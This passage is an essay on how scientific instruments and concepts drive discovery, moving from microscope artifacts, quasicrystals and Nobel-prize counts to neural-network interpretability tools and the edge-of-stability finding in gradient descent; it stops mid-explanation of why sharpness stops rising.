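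The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1981 that one reason to believe what we see through a microscope is that physically different instruments give the same result. Ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes all show the same pattern of dots, called dense bodies, in certain cells. These microscopes work in different ways and have different faults, so it would be an absurd coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

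The mesosome is a difficult case for this argument, which philosophers call robustness. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that for 15 years microscopists had prepared bacteria using various techniques and taken the results as support for mesosomes. He concluded that robustness had failed to distinguish a real structure from an artifact.

Agreement between techniques fails to rule out an artifact when the techniques share the step that causes the error. Suppose a technique shows a structure 90 percent of the time if the structure is real and 10 percent of the time if it is not. One sighting then multiplies the odds that the structure is real by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A sighting by a second, independent technique with the same rates multiplies them by 9 again, for a total of 81. But if both techniques begin with the same fixation, and the fixation creates the false structure, the second technique will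 show whatever the first one showed, and the total stays at 9 however many such techniques are added.

*Defending Robustness* (1994), by the philosopher Sylvia Culp, answers Rasmussen by arguing that microbiologists had used, or at least could have used, agreement between methods to show that the mesosome was not a real structure. Her argument is plausible if one counts only methods that are likely to err in different ways. Freeze-fracturing cells can damage them differently from slicing them frozen, and results from both methods suggested that fixation produced mesosomes.

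Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubts that agreement matters so much. He thinks microbiologists used what he calls "reliable process reasoning", in which they first judged whether a method was reliable and then believed what it showed. It is difficult to judge a method without already knowing the right answer. There was some independent evidence for freezing, however. Hans Moor and a colleague had found that frozen yeast cells could go on growing after they thawed, so freezing had evidently not wrecked them. The finding was about yeast rather than *B. subtilis*, but it did not depend on anyone's opinion of mesosomes.

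Rasmussen later went further and argued that microbiologists had no constant method, and that this is typical of experimental work. Hudson reexamined the same research papers and found the same kind of reasoning throughout. Rasmussen's argument gives some reason to doubt that microbiologists followed any single rule, but Nanninga's decisive comparison was an ordinary controlled experiment in which he changed the suspected step and kept the freezing and fracturing. Culp's and Hudson's accounts both fit this experiment fairly well.

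### Other checks on an instrument

Hacking's second argument is that people have good reason to trust a microscope when it shows a pattern they know because they made it. A manufacturer draws a large grid with labelled squares, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal in the same pattern. Under a microscope, the tiny metal grid looks just like the drawing.

Testing the microscope on a metal grid would not have exposed the mesosome as an artifact, because a grid has no membranes for osmium to disturb. The test checks the lenses but not the fixation. The microscope's image of the folds was accurate, since they were in the specimen by the time anyone looked at it. To check the preparation, microscopists would have needed a cell whose membrane structure they already knew.

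His third argument is that a successful intervention, such as injecting fluid into a cell and seeing it swell as expected, supports both the observation and the instrument. But interfering with the cell can mislead when the artifact depends on the cell's condition. A microbiologist in 1965 who believed that mesosomes were real parts of the membrane might have predicted that a poison that attacks membranes would change them, and the diaphorin experiment suggests that the prediction would have come true. Nanninga interfered with the preparation instead, which was a much better test.

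Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, accepts Hacking's arguments but notes that some researchers have only one kind of apparatus or cannot interfere with what they study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his seven further checks:

1. See whether the apparatus reproduces known results, as a new spectrometer should reproduce Balmer's lines.
2. See whether it shows artifacts that ought to be there, such as the spectrum of the oil in which a sample is mixed.
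3. Rule out other plausible explanations.
4. Ask whether a fault could produce so orderly a result. A bad telescope might show false spots near Jupiter, but hardly ones that obey Kepler's laws.
5. See whether a well-supported theory explains the result.
6. Use apparatus that itself rests on a well-supported theory.
7. Calculate how likely the result is by chance.

Five of the seven checks would have supported the view that mesosomes were real. The usual preparation also showed known structures such as the cell wall, the physics of the electron microscope was sound, and mesosomes appeared too regularly to be due to chance. They also had an orderly position next to the DNA. A theory of cell division explained why they were there, but this support was especially weak because electron micrographs had helped to inspire the theory. The second check helped Dubochet's group to recognise damage from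 the knife. The third would have worked, but only for someone who considered fixation as an alternative explanation.

Franklin does not claim that his checks guarantee a correct result or that every experiment needs all of them. The mesosome case suggests that some checks matter more than others, because one check on the step most likely to have gone wrong is more useful than four or five on the microscope.

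### Collins's circle

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that no list of checks can settle a real dispute about a new effect. A good detector is one that finds the effect if it exists, but people need a good detector to find out whether the effect exists. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. In his view, scientists escape it through a kind of negotiation in which careers and other interests matter as well as evidence.

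His main example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large metal bars. Six other experiments detected none. Weber could answer that the other detectors were not good enough, much as Blondlot's supporters had blamed other people's eyes.

Franklin replies that calibration breaks the circle. Weber's critics put sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, which Weber's apparatus and analysis could not do. Weber preferred a different method of analysis, so his critics tried it on their own data and still found no waves. He also admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

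Collins objects that a sound pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and that anyone who uses it assumes the two affect the detector in the same way. The objection is fair, and Franklin accepts in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that the case is not typical of physics. But the assumption is much more modest than the claim in dispute, and people can test it separately. The critics did so in part by searching for longer pulses than they had expected. In 2015 the American observatory LIGO detected gravitational waves, which were far too weak for Weber's bars to pick up.

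Wood had avoided this circle in another way at Nancy. He asked the people who claimed to see N-rays to say when the rays were there, and they could not, so he did not have to decide whose eyes were good enough to see them.

### Quasicrystals

People can also mistake a discovery for an artifact. On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. He saw sharp spots in rings of ten. Sharp spots meant that the atoms were ordered, but crystallographers had a proof that no crystal could have tenfold symmetry.

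The proof is short. Let a be the shortest distance between two equivalent points, A and B, in a repeating pattern. If turning the pattern through an angle θ leaves it unchanged, then turning B about A, and A about B in the opposite direction, must give two more equivalent points. The line between the new points is parallel to AB and has length

a(1 − 2 cos θ),

ignoring the sign. In a repeating pattern this must be a whole number times a, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. That allows turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees, as well as a full turn. A tenth of a turn is 36 degrees, which makes 2 cos θ about 1.618.

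The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at regular angles and their diffraction spots combine into a false symmetry. Shechtman looked for twins and found none. Even so, the head of his research group asked him to leave the group, and a journal rejected his first paper. He published in 1984 with three colleagues. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, kept arguing for twinning until he died in 1994.

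The doubters had some good reasons. Twinning was a known artifact, and electrons can scatter several times inside a crystal, which makes their patterns harder to interpret than X-ray patterns. Shechtman's grains were too small for the usual X-ray methods. By 1987 other groups had grown larger ones, and X-rays showed the forbidden symmetry too. Better specimens gave sharper spots, whereas N-rays never became easier to see and the canals disappeared when viewed through better telescopes.

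The proof was correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. Crystallographers had assumed that an orderly solid must repeat, because every one they had studied did. Mathematicians already knew of orderly patterns that never repeat. At the end of 1984, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt used such patterns to explain Shechtman's spots and named the new solids quasicrystals. In the early 1990s, the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to include them.

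## Do tools or concepts drive scientific change?

Some examples suggest that tools matter more than ideas in science, and others suggest the reverse. The discovery of quasicrystals began with a diffraction pattern that crystallographers thought impossible, whereas dislocation theory was 22 years old when microscopists first photographed dislocations in metals. Since individual examples can't settle the question, some people have tried counting cases.

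In the best-known count, from *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed about twenty scientific revolutions of the previous 500 years to new tools and seven to new concepts. The seven were quantum mechanics and the revolutions of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. In a talk that Rickard excerpts, Dyson complained that Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had misled a generation into thinking that all revolutions come from concepts. He thought Kuhn had generalised from a single example, quantum mechanics.

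Dyson's two main examples of tool-driven revolutions, Galileo's use of the telescope and the discovery of DNA's structure by X-ray diffraction, also depended on theory. Copernicus published his sun-centred theory more than sixty years before Galileo saw Jupiter's moons, and much of the telescope's importance came from the support it gave that theory. Dyson counted Copernicus as a concept-driven revolution and Galileo as a tool-driven one, but someone else could reasonably count them as a single long revolution. X-ray diffraction began with Laue's prediction. Dyson's concept-driven examples also include work that depended on measurement, since Newton explained laws of planetary motion that Johannes Kepler had found in Tycho Brahe's data.

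Dyson sometimes made a weaker claim. Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* summarises his 2012 essay in *Science* as saying that revolutions owe at least as much to tools as to ideas. *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) quotes him as saying that science needs both, and that Kuhn and the historian Peter Galison differ mainly in emphasis. The weaker claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often tools come first.

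### Kuhn and Galison

Dyson was unfair to Kuhn, who also wrote about the discoveries of oxygen and X-rays. Schindler (2025) notes in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* that Kuhn thought X-rays had changed how physicists did experiments without overturning any theory. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) treats the discovery of X-rays as the model example of a surprise that immediately prompts theorising.

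Kuhn's best argument against putting tools first, made in his 1961 paper "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science", is that people seldom get from a table of numbers to a law unless they already have some idea of the law. Fisher, in *Kuhn and Measurement*, quotes Kuhn's remark that scientists often need to know "what numbers they should be making nature yield". One of Kuhn's examples was Atwood's machine, two weights hung over a pulley, which gave a direct test of Newton's second law about a century after Newton published it.

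Osborne Reynolds fits Kuhn's account well, because he found the ratio now named after him in the equations before he put dye in a pipe. Balmer, however, got an exact law from four wavelengths with no theory of the atom, only a hunch that a simple formula existed. Kuhn was probably right about what usually happens, but there are important exceptions like Balmer.

Kuhn also thought that precise measurement could push a field into crisis, because a clear numerical disagreement is hard to explain away. Rubens's heat measurements disagreed with Wien's formula in this way. Instruments therefore had a role in Kuhn's theory, mostly in creating problems for existing ideas.

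In *Practice All the Way Down*, Galison connects Kuhn's emphasis on theory to his training. During the Second World War Kuhn calculated how to jam German radar, and his doctoral thesis improved a method for calculating the properties of simple metals. The thesis used no new instruments or theoretical concepts. For one property of lithium, his method gave 0.706, compared with 0.700 from an earlier method. Galison thinks Kuhn came to see physics "from theory down, not observation up". Kuhn's training may explain why he paid more attention to concepts than to tools, but it does not show that he was wrong.

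*Image and Logic* (1997), Galison's history of particle detectors, describes theorists, experimenters and instrument builders as separate communities with their own skills and standards. Each has its own upheavals, usually at different times from the others. For example, the cloud chamber, in which particles leave trails of droplets, came into use before quantum mechanics and stayed in use long after it. Galison compares these staggered changes to a brick wall, which is strong because the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next. Dyson's description of Galison as the champion of tools therefore does not quite match Galison's own position.

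In Galison's title, "image" refers to detectors that make pictures and "logic" to electronic detectors that count events. The discovery of neutral currents used both. If Galison is right, instruments lead at some times and theory at others, and we have no reason to expect a fixed ratio like Dyson's.

### Craft and knowledge in things

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, was closer to Dyson's view. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) describes him as arguing that new laboratory tools often come before theories and shape them. His 1983 lecture "Of Sealing Wax and String" was about craftsmen "with brains in their fingertips", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*. Price thought great changes of outlook came more often from new techniques than from inspired thought. A laboratory with a new technique tries it on everything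 within reach, and some of the results are surprising.

People soon used the powder method of X-ray diffraction on steel, brass and many other materials. But Debye and Scherrer could make sense of its sharp lines only because Bragg's law already existed.

The philosopher Davis Baird argued in *Thing Knowledge* (2004) that an instrument can itself be a form of knowledge. In 1821 Michael Faraday built a device in which a wire carrying an electric current circled a magnet. Physicists disagreed about the cause. Faraday sent colleagues small working copies of the device, and they could all produce the motion whatever they thought of his explanation. Baird holds that the device contained knowledge that nobody had yet put into an agreed theory. Other instruments contain knowledge because their makers built established theory into them. An operator who knows no atomic physics can use a modern spectrometer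 to measure how much of each element a metal contains.

One can object that a motor isn't knowledge, because knowledge has to be true and a motor is neither true nor false. It might be better to say that Faraday's motor gave people a reliable ability. Either way, Baird's examples make Dyson's categories less distinct, because an instrument like the spectrometer is partly a product of earlier concepts.

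### The argument in neuroscience

Bickle (2016), in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, makes one of the strongest claims for tools. He argues that the revolutions in neuroscience over the previous 60 years turned "exclusively on the development of new experimental tools", and gives four examples. Fine electrodes let researchers record from single nerve cells. Gene targeting let them disable a chosen gene in a mammal. Scanners showed activity in the working human brain. Optogenetics made selected nerve cells sensitive to light, so researchers could switch them on or off.

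Bickle gives a detailed history of gene targeting. By the late 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that animals learn by long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between nerve cells. Richard Morris had given rats a drug that blocks it. The rats were poor at learning the position of a platform hidden under cloudy water, but performed normally when a visible marker showed where it was. This was good evidence, but the drug might have disrupted the brain's circuits in some other way, and researchers agreed that similar drugs would have the same problem. Alcino Silva and colleagues instead bred mice that lacked the gene for an enzyme thought to be important in potentiation. The mice had weaker potentiation and did poorly on the hidden-platform task.

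Bickle is right that this case does not follow Kuhn's pattern, since nobody was trying to save a theory from an anomaly. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the old tool, but they wanted a better one in order to test a hypothesis they already had. The case therefore gives little support to Bickle's broader claim about laboratory sciences, in *Putting Theory in its Place*, that theory is "secondary to and entirely dependent upon" new tools. David Hubel's metal microelectrode is a better example. Bickle (2018), in *In Praise of ... Engineering??*, argues that engineering concerns drove the electrode's development and that theory lagged behind.

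Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, concludes nearly the opposite, that tools played only a minor part. One of his examples is the Golgi stain, which lets anatomists see individual nerve cells in full. Camillo Golgi, who invented it, thought the nervous system was a continuous network, but Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain to argue that it consists of separate cells. Parker gives the stain less credit than Cajal's idea of studying simple nervous systems and early stages of development, where the structure is easier to make out.

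Another of Parker's examples is the idea that different parts of the brain's outer layer do different jobs. He traces its rise to Franz Joseph Gall, who tried to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. Gall was wrong about the details and used no new technique. Parker also thinks that optogenetics has mostly given better answers to old questions. One celebrated experiment identified a centre for thirst in a part of the brain that researchers had linked to drinking since at least 1970. Edward Boyden, who helped develop optogenetics, wrote in 2015 that it had led to "no major paradigm shift".

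The Golgi stain shows that a tool can fail to settle a question by itself. The stain may still have been important, and Parker himself calls it crucial. Judging its importance would require estimating when, without the stain, people would have accepted that nerve cells are separate.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "revolution". Parker uses Kuhn's, in which a revolution replaces one set of concepts with an incompatible one. A tool that only makes old questions easier to answer can't cause a revolution in this sense, however much it changes laboratory work. Bickle counts as a revolution any development that makes a great deal of new work possible. Parker's standard is so strict that he excludes the discovery of DNA's structure, because it overthrew no earlier paradigm, while Dyson cites the same discovery as a prime example of a tool-driven revolution. The Stanford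 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) notes that people still dispute whether any strictly Kuhnian revolution has ever happened.

*Why have “revolutionary” tools found purchase in memory science?* (2023) adds that the success of one tool depends on which others researchers have adopted. For example, without Morris's water maze and the electrodes that measure potentiation, Silva could have bred gene-targeted mice but learned little from them.

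### Counts of prize-winning discoveries

Larger samples depend less on which examples a writer prefers. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won science Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022, and another 228 from seven books listing the hundred greatest scientists. Krauss classified each discovery by the methods in its main publication. Observation was used in 94 percent, hypothesis testing in 81 percent and experiments in 75 percent. Every Nobel-winning discovery used what he calls a sophisticated method or instrument.

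This last result supports Dyson less strongly than it seems to, because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as methods. Roger Penrose's proof about black holes therefore qualifies, though it involved no observation or experiment. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that would not qualify. A discovery can also use an instrument that did not prompt it.

Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, uses a narrower category, discoveries that were themselves new methods or tools, and finds that 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries (28 percent) belong to it. He also studied the ten tools that later prize-winning work relied on most, and concluded that they generally came from practical shortcomings in older tools rather than from abstract theorising. X-ray diffraction is on his list but fits this conclusion poorly, because Laue started with a theoretical question about waves in a crystal.

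Krauss, in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, also argues against Kuhn, on the grounds that scientists have abandoned only 1 percent of more than 750 major discoveries. But modern lists of great discoveries are a poor place to look for abandoned theories, because nobody now would include a theory like caloric.

There is better evidence that scientists are putting more effort into tools. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) analysed more than 3 million articles from 1980 to 2019 and found that the share whose main contribution was a new method had doubled. They did not measure how many of these methods led to a theory.

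Schindler comes closest to asking which came first. He examined the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024 and kept the 33 awards for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property, setting aside 27 for instruments and 11 for modelling or general theory. For each of the 33 discoveries, he recorded when someone first observed it and when someone first understood correctly what it was. Observation came first in 19 cases and prediction in 14. If each were equally likely to come first, observation would do so in at least 19 of 33 cases about one time in four, so this is very weak evidence that observation usually leads.

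The delays differed much more. The median wait was one year from a surprising observation to a correct explanation, and 38 years from a prediction to an observation. Schindler suggests that the experiments needed to confirm predictions can be very difficult, and that the Nobel committee may prefer the difficult ones.

The one-year figure is probably too optimistic for other cases, because observations that remain unexplained rarely win a prize and so rarely enter the sample. Only one of the 33 prizes went to a discovery that nobody had yet explained correctly, high-temperature superconductors. Even within the sample, some explanations took a long time, including 46 years for ordinary superconductivity.

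Schindler had to make some difficult decisions about whether theory or observation came first. For example, in 1967 James Bjorken predicted a pattern in how protons scatter electrons. Experimenters found it the next year without using his prediction, then asked him to help interpret it. Schindler counts this evidence for quarks as a case where observation came first, because the prediction did not guide the experiment.

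Schindler lists the 2015 detection of gravitational waves as a prediction that came true, while Krauss uses it to illustrate how new methods drive discovery. Both are right, because Einstein's theory predicted the waves and nobody could detect them until LIGO existed. The claims that theory came first and that the discovery needed a new tool are compatible, though much of the dispute about tools and concepts treats them as rivals.

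### Engines, metals, flows and spectra

An instrument can lead theory in one episode and follow it in another, so it makes more sense to classify episodes than instruments. Eighteen episodes from the histories of engines, metals, flows and spectra divide as follows.

| Instrument and episode | What it supplied | Which came first | What else the theory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam indicator: Carnot's theory | Work drawn as an area | Neither; Carnot did not use it | The idea of a reversible engine |
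| Steam indicator: missing steam | An estimate of the steam in the cylinder | Instrument | Thermodynamics, wall temperatures, leak tests |
| Microscope: pearlite | Alternating plates in slowly cooled steel | Instrument | Cooling curves and the phase rule |
| Microscope: martensite | Needles in quenched steel | Instrument | X-ray diffraction and dislocation theory |
| X-rays: diffraction by crystals | Spots on a photographic plate | Theory, partly mistaken | Bragg's law |
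| X-rays: brass and similar alloys | The same structure in different alloys | Regularity | Quantum theory of electrons |
| X-rays: age hardening | Thin flakes of copper atoms | Theory | Measurements of how much copper aluminium dissolves |
| Stretching tests: weak crystals | Strengths far below the calculated ones | Instrument | Frenkel's calculation and the known crystal lattice |
| Electron microscope: dislocations | Moving dark lines in metal foils | Theory | Earlier stretching tests |
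| Dye in a pipe: Reynolds number | Confirmation that one ratio matters | Theory | Equations of fluid flow |
| Dye in a pipe: sudden eddies | An onset more abrupt than expected | Instrument | An account of how larger disturbances grow |
| Water channel: boundary layer | Pictures of flow leaving a surface | Theory, probably | Flow equations and a problem from a factory duct |
| Hydrogen bubbles: streaks | A regular pattern near a wall | Instrument | Computed solutions of the flow equations |
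| Wind tunnel: drag of a sphere | A sudden fall in drag | Instrument | Boundary layer theory |
| Wind tunnel: waves in smooth flow | Waves that grow or fade as calculated | Theory | A tunnel with very little turbulence |
| Spectroscope: hydrogen | Exact wavelengths | Regularity | The atomic nucleus and Planck's constant |
| Heated cavity: radiation law | Energy at long wavelengths | Regularity | Thermodynamics and energy in portions |
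| Electron diffraction: quasicrystals | A supposedly impossible symmetry | Instrument | Mathematics of patterns that never repeat |

The instrument came first in eight episodes, theory in six and a regularity in three. In the remaining episode, Carnot's, the indicator already existed but apparently played no part. These counts, like Schindler's figures, show a small lead for instruments that could easily be due to chance or to the choice of cases.

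The last column shows that in all eight episodes where the instrument came first, the explanation needed something the instrument could not supply. When the missing part already existed, the explanation could come quickly. Prandtl already had his boundary layer theory, and he explained the sudden fall in a sphere's drag about two years after Eiffel found it. Explaining quasicrystals took under three years because mathematicians had already studied patterns that never repeat. Explaining martensite took decades because X-ray diffraction and dislocation theory did not exist when microscopists first saw its needles.

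The totals also depend on how one divides the history. If the table included the dislocation loops in quenched aluminium and the large vortices in mixing layers, which were both surprises, the instrument would come first in ten episodes instead of eight. The radiation law counts as a regularity because Planck had his formula before he derived it, but Rubens's measurements prompted the formula, so putting the instrument first would be just as reasonable. Dislocations appear as two episodes with opposite orders, and someone who treats their whole history as one case has to choose where it starts.

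### Instruments that nobody counts

Most of these instruments are famous because they helped to explain something. Many others were useful but led to no theory. The Wright brothers' balance, for example, gave them excellent tables of lift but did not lead to an explanation of it. Histories of great discoveries tend to leave out such instruments, along with theories that nobody managed to test.

The table also leaves out N-rays, the canals of Mars and the mesosomes of *Bacillus subtilis*, because these turned out to be artifacts. Someone making the same table in 1903 might well have listed N-rays as a case where the instrument came first. Removing the artifacts with hindsight makes new instruments look more reliable than they seemed at the time.

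Dyson's ratio can also mislead people about how likely a new instrument is to lead to a theory. Suppose inventors make 1,000 new instruments, 20 of them lead to new theories, and another 10 theories arise without any new instrument. Instruments then led to two thirds of the theories, but only 2 percent of the instruments led to a theory. Dyson's count of about twenty revolutions out of twenty-seven corresponds to the two thirds. To estimate the share of instruments that lead to a theory, someone would have to start with a list of instruments drawn up before anyone knew what they would reveal, such as an instrument maker's old catalogue, and find out what came of each, whereas Dyson, Krauss and Schindler all started from the successes.

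## Interpretability tools and the theory of neural networks

Over roughly the past decade, people have built tools for looking inside neural networks. Unlike the older instruments, these tools are too new for anyone to know how much they will help explain.

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, go into the next layer. To train the network, a program measures its error on examples, called the loss, and works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a setting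 called the learning rate controls the size of each move. Nobody chooses the individual weights, so the engineers who train a network usually can't say how it does its task.

### Everything on record

Callendar and Nicolson had to bore holes in an iron cylinder to measure the temperature of its walls, but nothing inside a neural network is physically hidden. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and loss value, and already know the exact rule by which the weights change. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Nguyen (2026) adds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that physicists must check whether their equations fit the real material, whereas a network consists of its equations. When theory fails to predict a network's behaviour,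 it is because people can't make sense of the mathematics.

This applies only to people who have the weights. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) notes that ordinary users of commercial language models can't inspect the weights.

Interpretability tools do a different job from most older instruments. A steam indicator recorded a pressure that nobody could otherwise see, whereas an interpretability tool reduces billions of numbers, which anyone with the weights can see, to a few that a person can understand. It is less like a lens than like the algorithm in ptychography that builds a picture from overlapping diffraction patterns. Researchers can also change one activation and repeat the calculation with everything else exactly the same, a kind of controlled experiment that metallurgists could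 not do with individual atoms.

### Probes

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Its input is the activations at one layer for many examples, each with a label, such as whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable. The researcher fits a formula, often

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where x is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability that the sentence is favourable, and w and b are numbers chosen to fit the labels. The output is the formula's accuracy on new examples, along with w, which is a direction in the space of activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present. The network may not use it.

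### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what the researcher thought to look for. To find out what else a network represents, researchers first looked at single neurons, the units that each produce one activation. They hoped each neuron would represent one feature, a property of the input such as a vertical edge, but many did not. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cars and cats.

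In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in it typically overlap by 1/√1000, or about 3 percent. If n features are active at once in d dimensions, their overlaps with any other feature add up to interference of about √(n/d) of a feature's own strength. In 1,000 dimensions, the interference from 20 active features is about 14 percent of the signal, which the network can tolerate, but the interference from 1,000 is as strong as the signal.

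Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This suggests a way to undo it, which is to look for a description of the activations in which most features are usually off. A sparse autoencoder does that. Its input is a large collection of activation lists x from one place in the network. It turns each into a longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

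x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers must also limit the size of the columns of W₂, or training could reduce the penalty by making f tiny and W₂ huge. The result is a set of directions, and people name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One well-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

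In this case, the superposition hypothesis came before the sparse autoencoder, though odd readings from single neurons had prompted it. Researchers found superposition in tiny networks when the features, which they had chosen themselves, were rarely active. The evidence from large networks is less direct, because a sparse autoencoder is built on the assumption that features are sparse.

Some people now doubt the interpretations of neurons that prompted this work. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post in 2026 that networks are more legible than people think. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata re-examined the neuron for cars and cats and found that it responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron has one meaning and researchers had misread it. Chris Potts of Stanford University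 called the post little more than a hunch. One reinterpreted neuron is not much evidence about the rest, but the post attracted considerable attention, including from OpenAI's chief executive, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

### Patching and circuit tracing

Probes and sparse autoencoders only read activations. Activation patching changes them, to find out which ones matter. Its input is a pair of similar prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second with one of the saved activations in place of its own. The output is the effect on the answer. Suppose the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and the patch raises the second to 2. The patch has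 then restored

(2 − (−4))/(4 − (−4)) = 0.75

of the difference, so that activation probably carries much of the information about the country.

Circuit tracing uses sparse features to study what causes a network's output. Researchers first train a set of sparse features to reproduce the output of parts of the network. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak links, which leaves a diagram of the main steps. When Anthropic's model Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, and these, with features for capitals, led to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

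In July 2026, Anthropic published another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026). The lens measures the average effect of each activation on the model's eventual output across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active among these concepts, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using these concepts, it still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

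An existing theory from neuroscience helped to shape these experiments. It proposes that the brain has a global workspace, a small set of contents available for speech and deliberate thought. The researchers used a new tool to test Claude for five properties of such a workspace.

### The edge of stability

Measuring sharpness led to a theory of how neural networks train, and this is the clearest case of a measurement leading to a theory of neural networks. It involved none of these interpretability tools.

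The loss is like a landscape with one dimension for each weight, and sharpness is its curvature in the most steeply curved direction. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of all the second derivatives of the loss. For a network with a million weights, that table has a trillion entries, so programs avoid writing it out. They shift the weights w slightly along a random direction v and see how the gradient changes:

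Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)]/ε.

They rescale the result, use it as the next v, and repeat. Each round stretches v most along the most curved direction, so v gradually turns towards that direction and the stretch factor approaches the sharpness.

To see why sharpness matters, take a single weight x and the loss L = ½Sx², a valley with curvature S and its lowest point at zero. The gradient is Sx. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes x to

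x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

Suppose η is 0.01. If S is 150, each step multiplies x by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the weight jumps across the valley and lands half as far from the minimum on the other side. If S is 250, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and after 20 steps the error is over 3,000 times its original size. The limit is S = 2/η, here 200, where the factor is −1.

Theorists had long known this limit and had proved that the loss falls at every step if the sharpness stays below it, which suggested that training succeeds because the sharpness does stay below it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during training in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a small network on 5,000 pictures, using all of them at every step. With a very low learning rate, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they called progressive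 sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rose until it reached the limit, which was 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time, as the calculation predicts. After about 215 steps, the loss jumped.

By the same calculation, the swings should have kept growing, but they did not. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling in the long run, with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability and found it in several kinds of network.

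In their best test, they changed the learning rate partway through training. When they cut it from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness started rising at once and stopped near 300. The limit also moved as theory predicts when they used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For the usual form of momentum, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction carried over and η is the learning rate. A coincidence or measurement error would be unlikely to produce both results.

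Training can stay below the limit, but it is then very slow. In one larger network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were too small to restrain it. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009.

The discovery had precedents. A 2018 table by Lei Wu and colleagues already contained final sharpness values close to 2/η, and Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had more or less conjectured the pattern in 2020 but ran no experiments that used all the data at every step. Still, Cohen and colleagues established a formula that fitted their measurements and that nobody could explain.

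### Why the sharpness stops rising

An explanation followed about eighteen months later. The curvature of a real loss landscape varies from place to place, unlike that of the quadratic valley. Suppose the weights are bouncing across a valley at a distance x from its floor. The bouncing adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the curvature across the valley. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving along the valley to where S is smaller, so the bouncing pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

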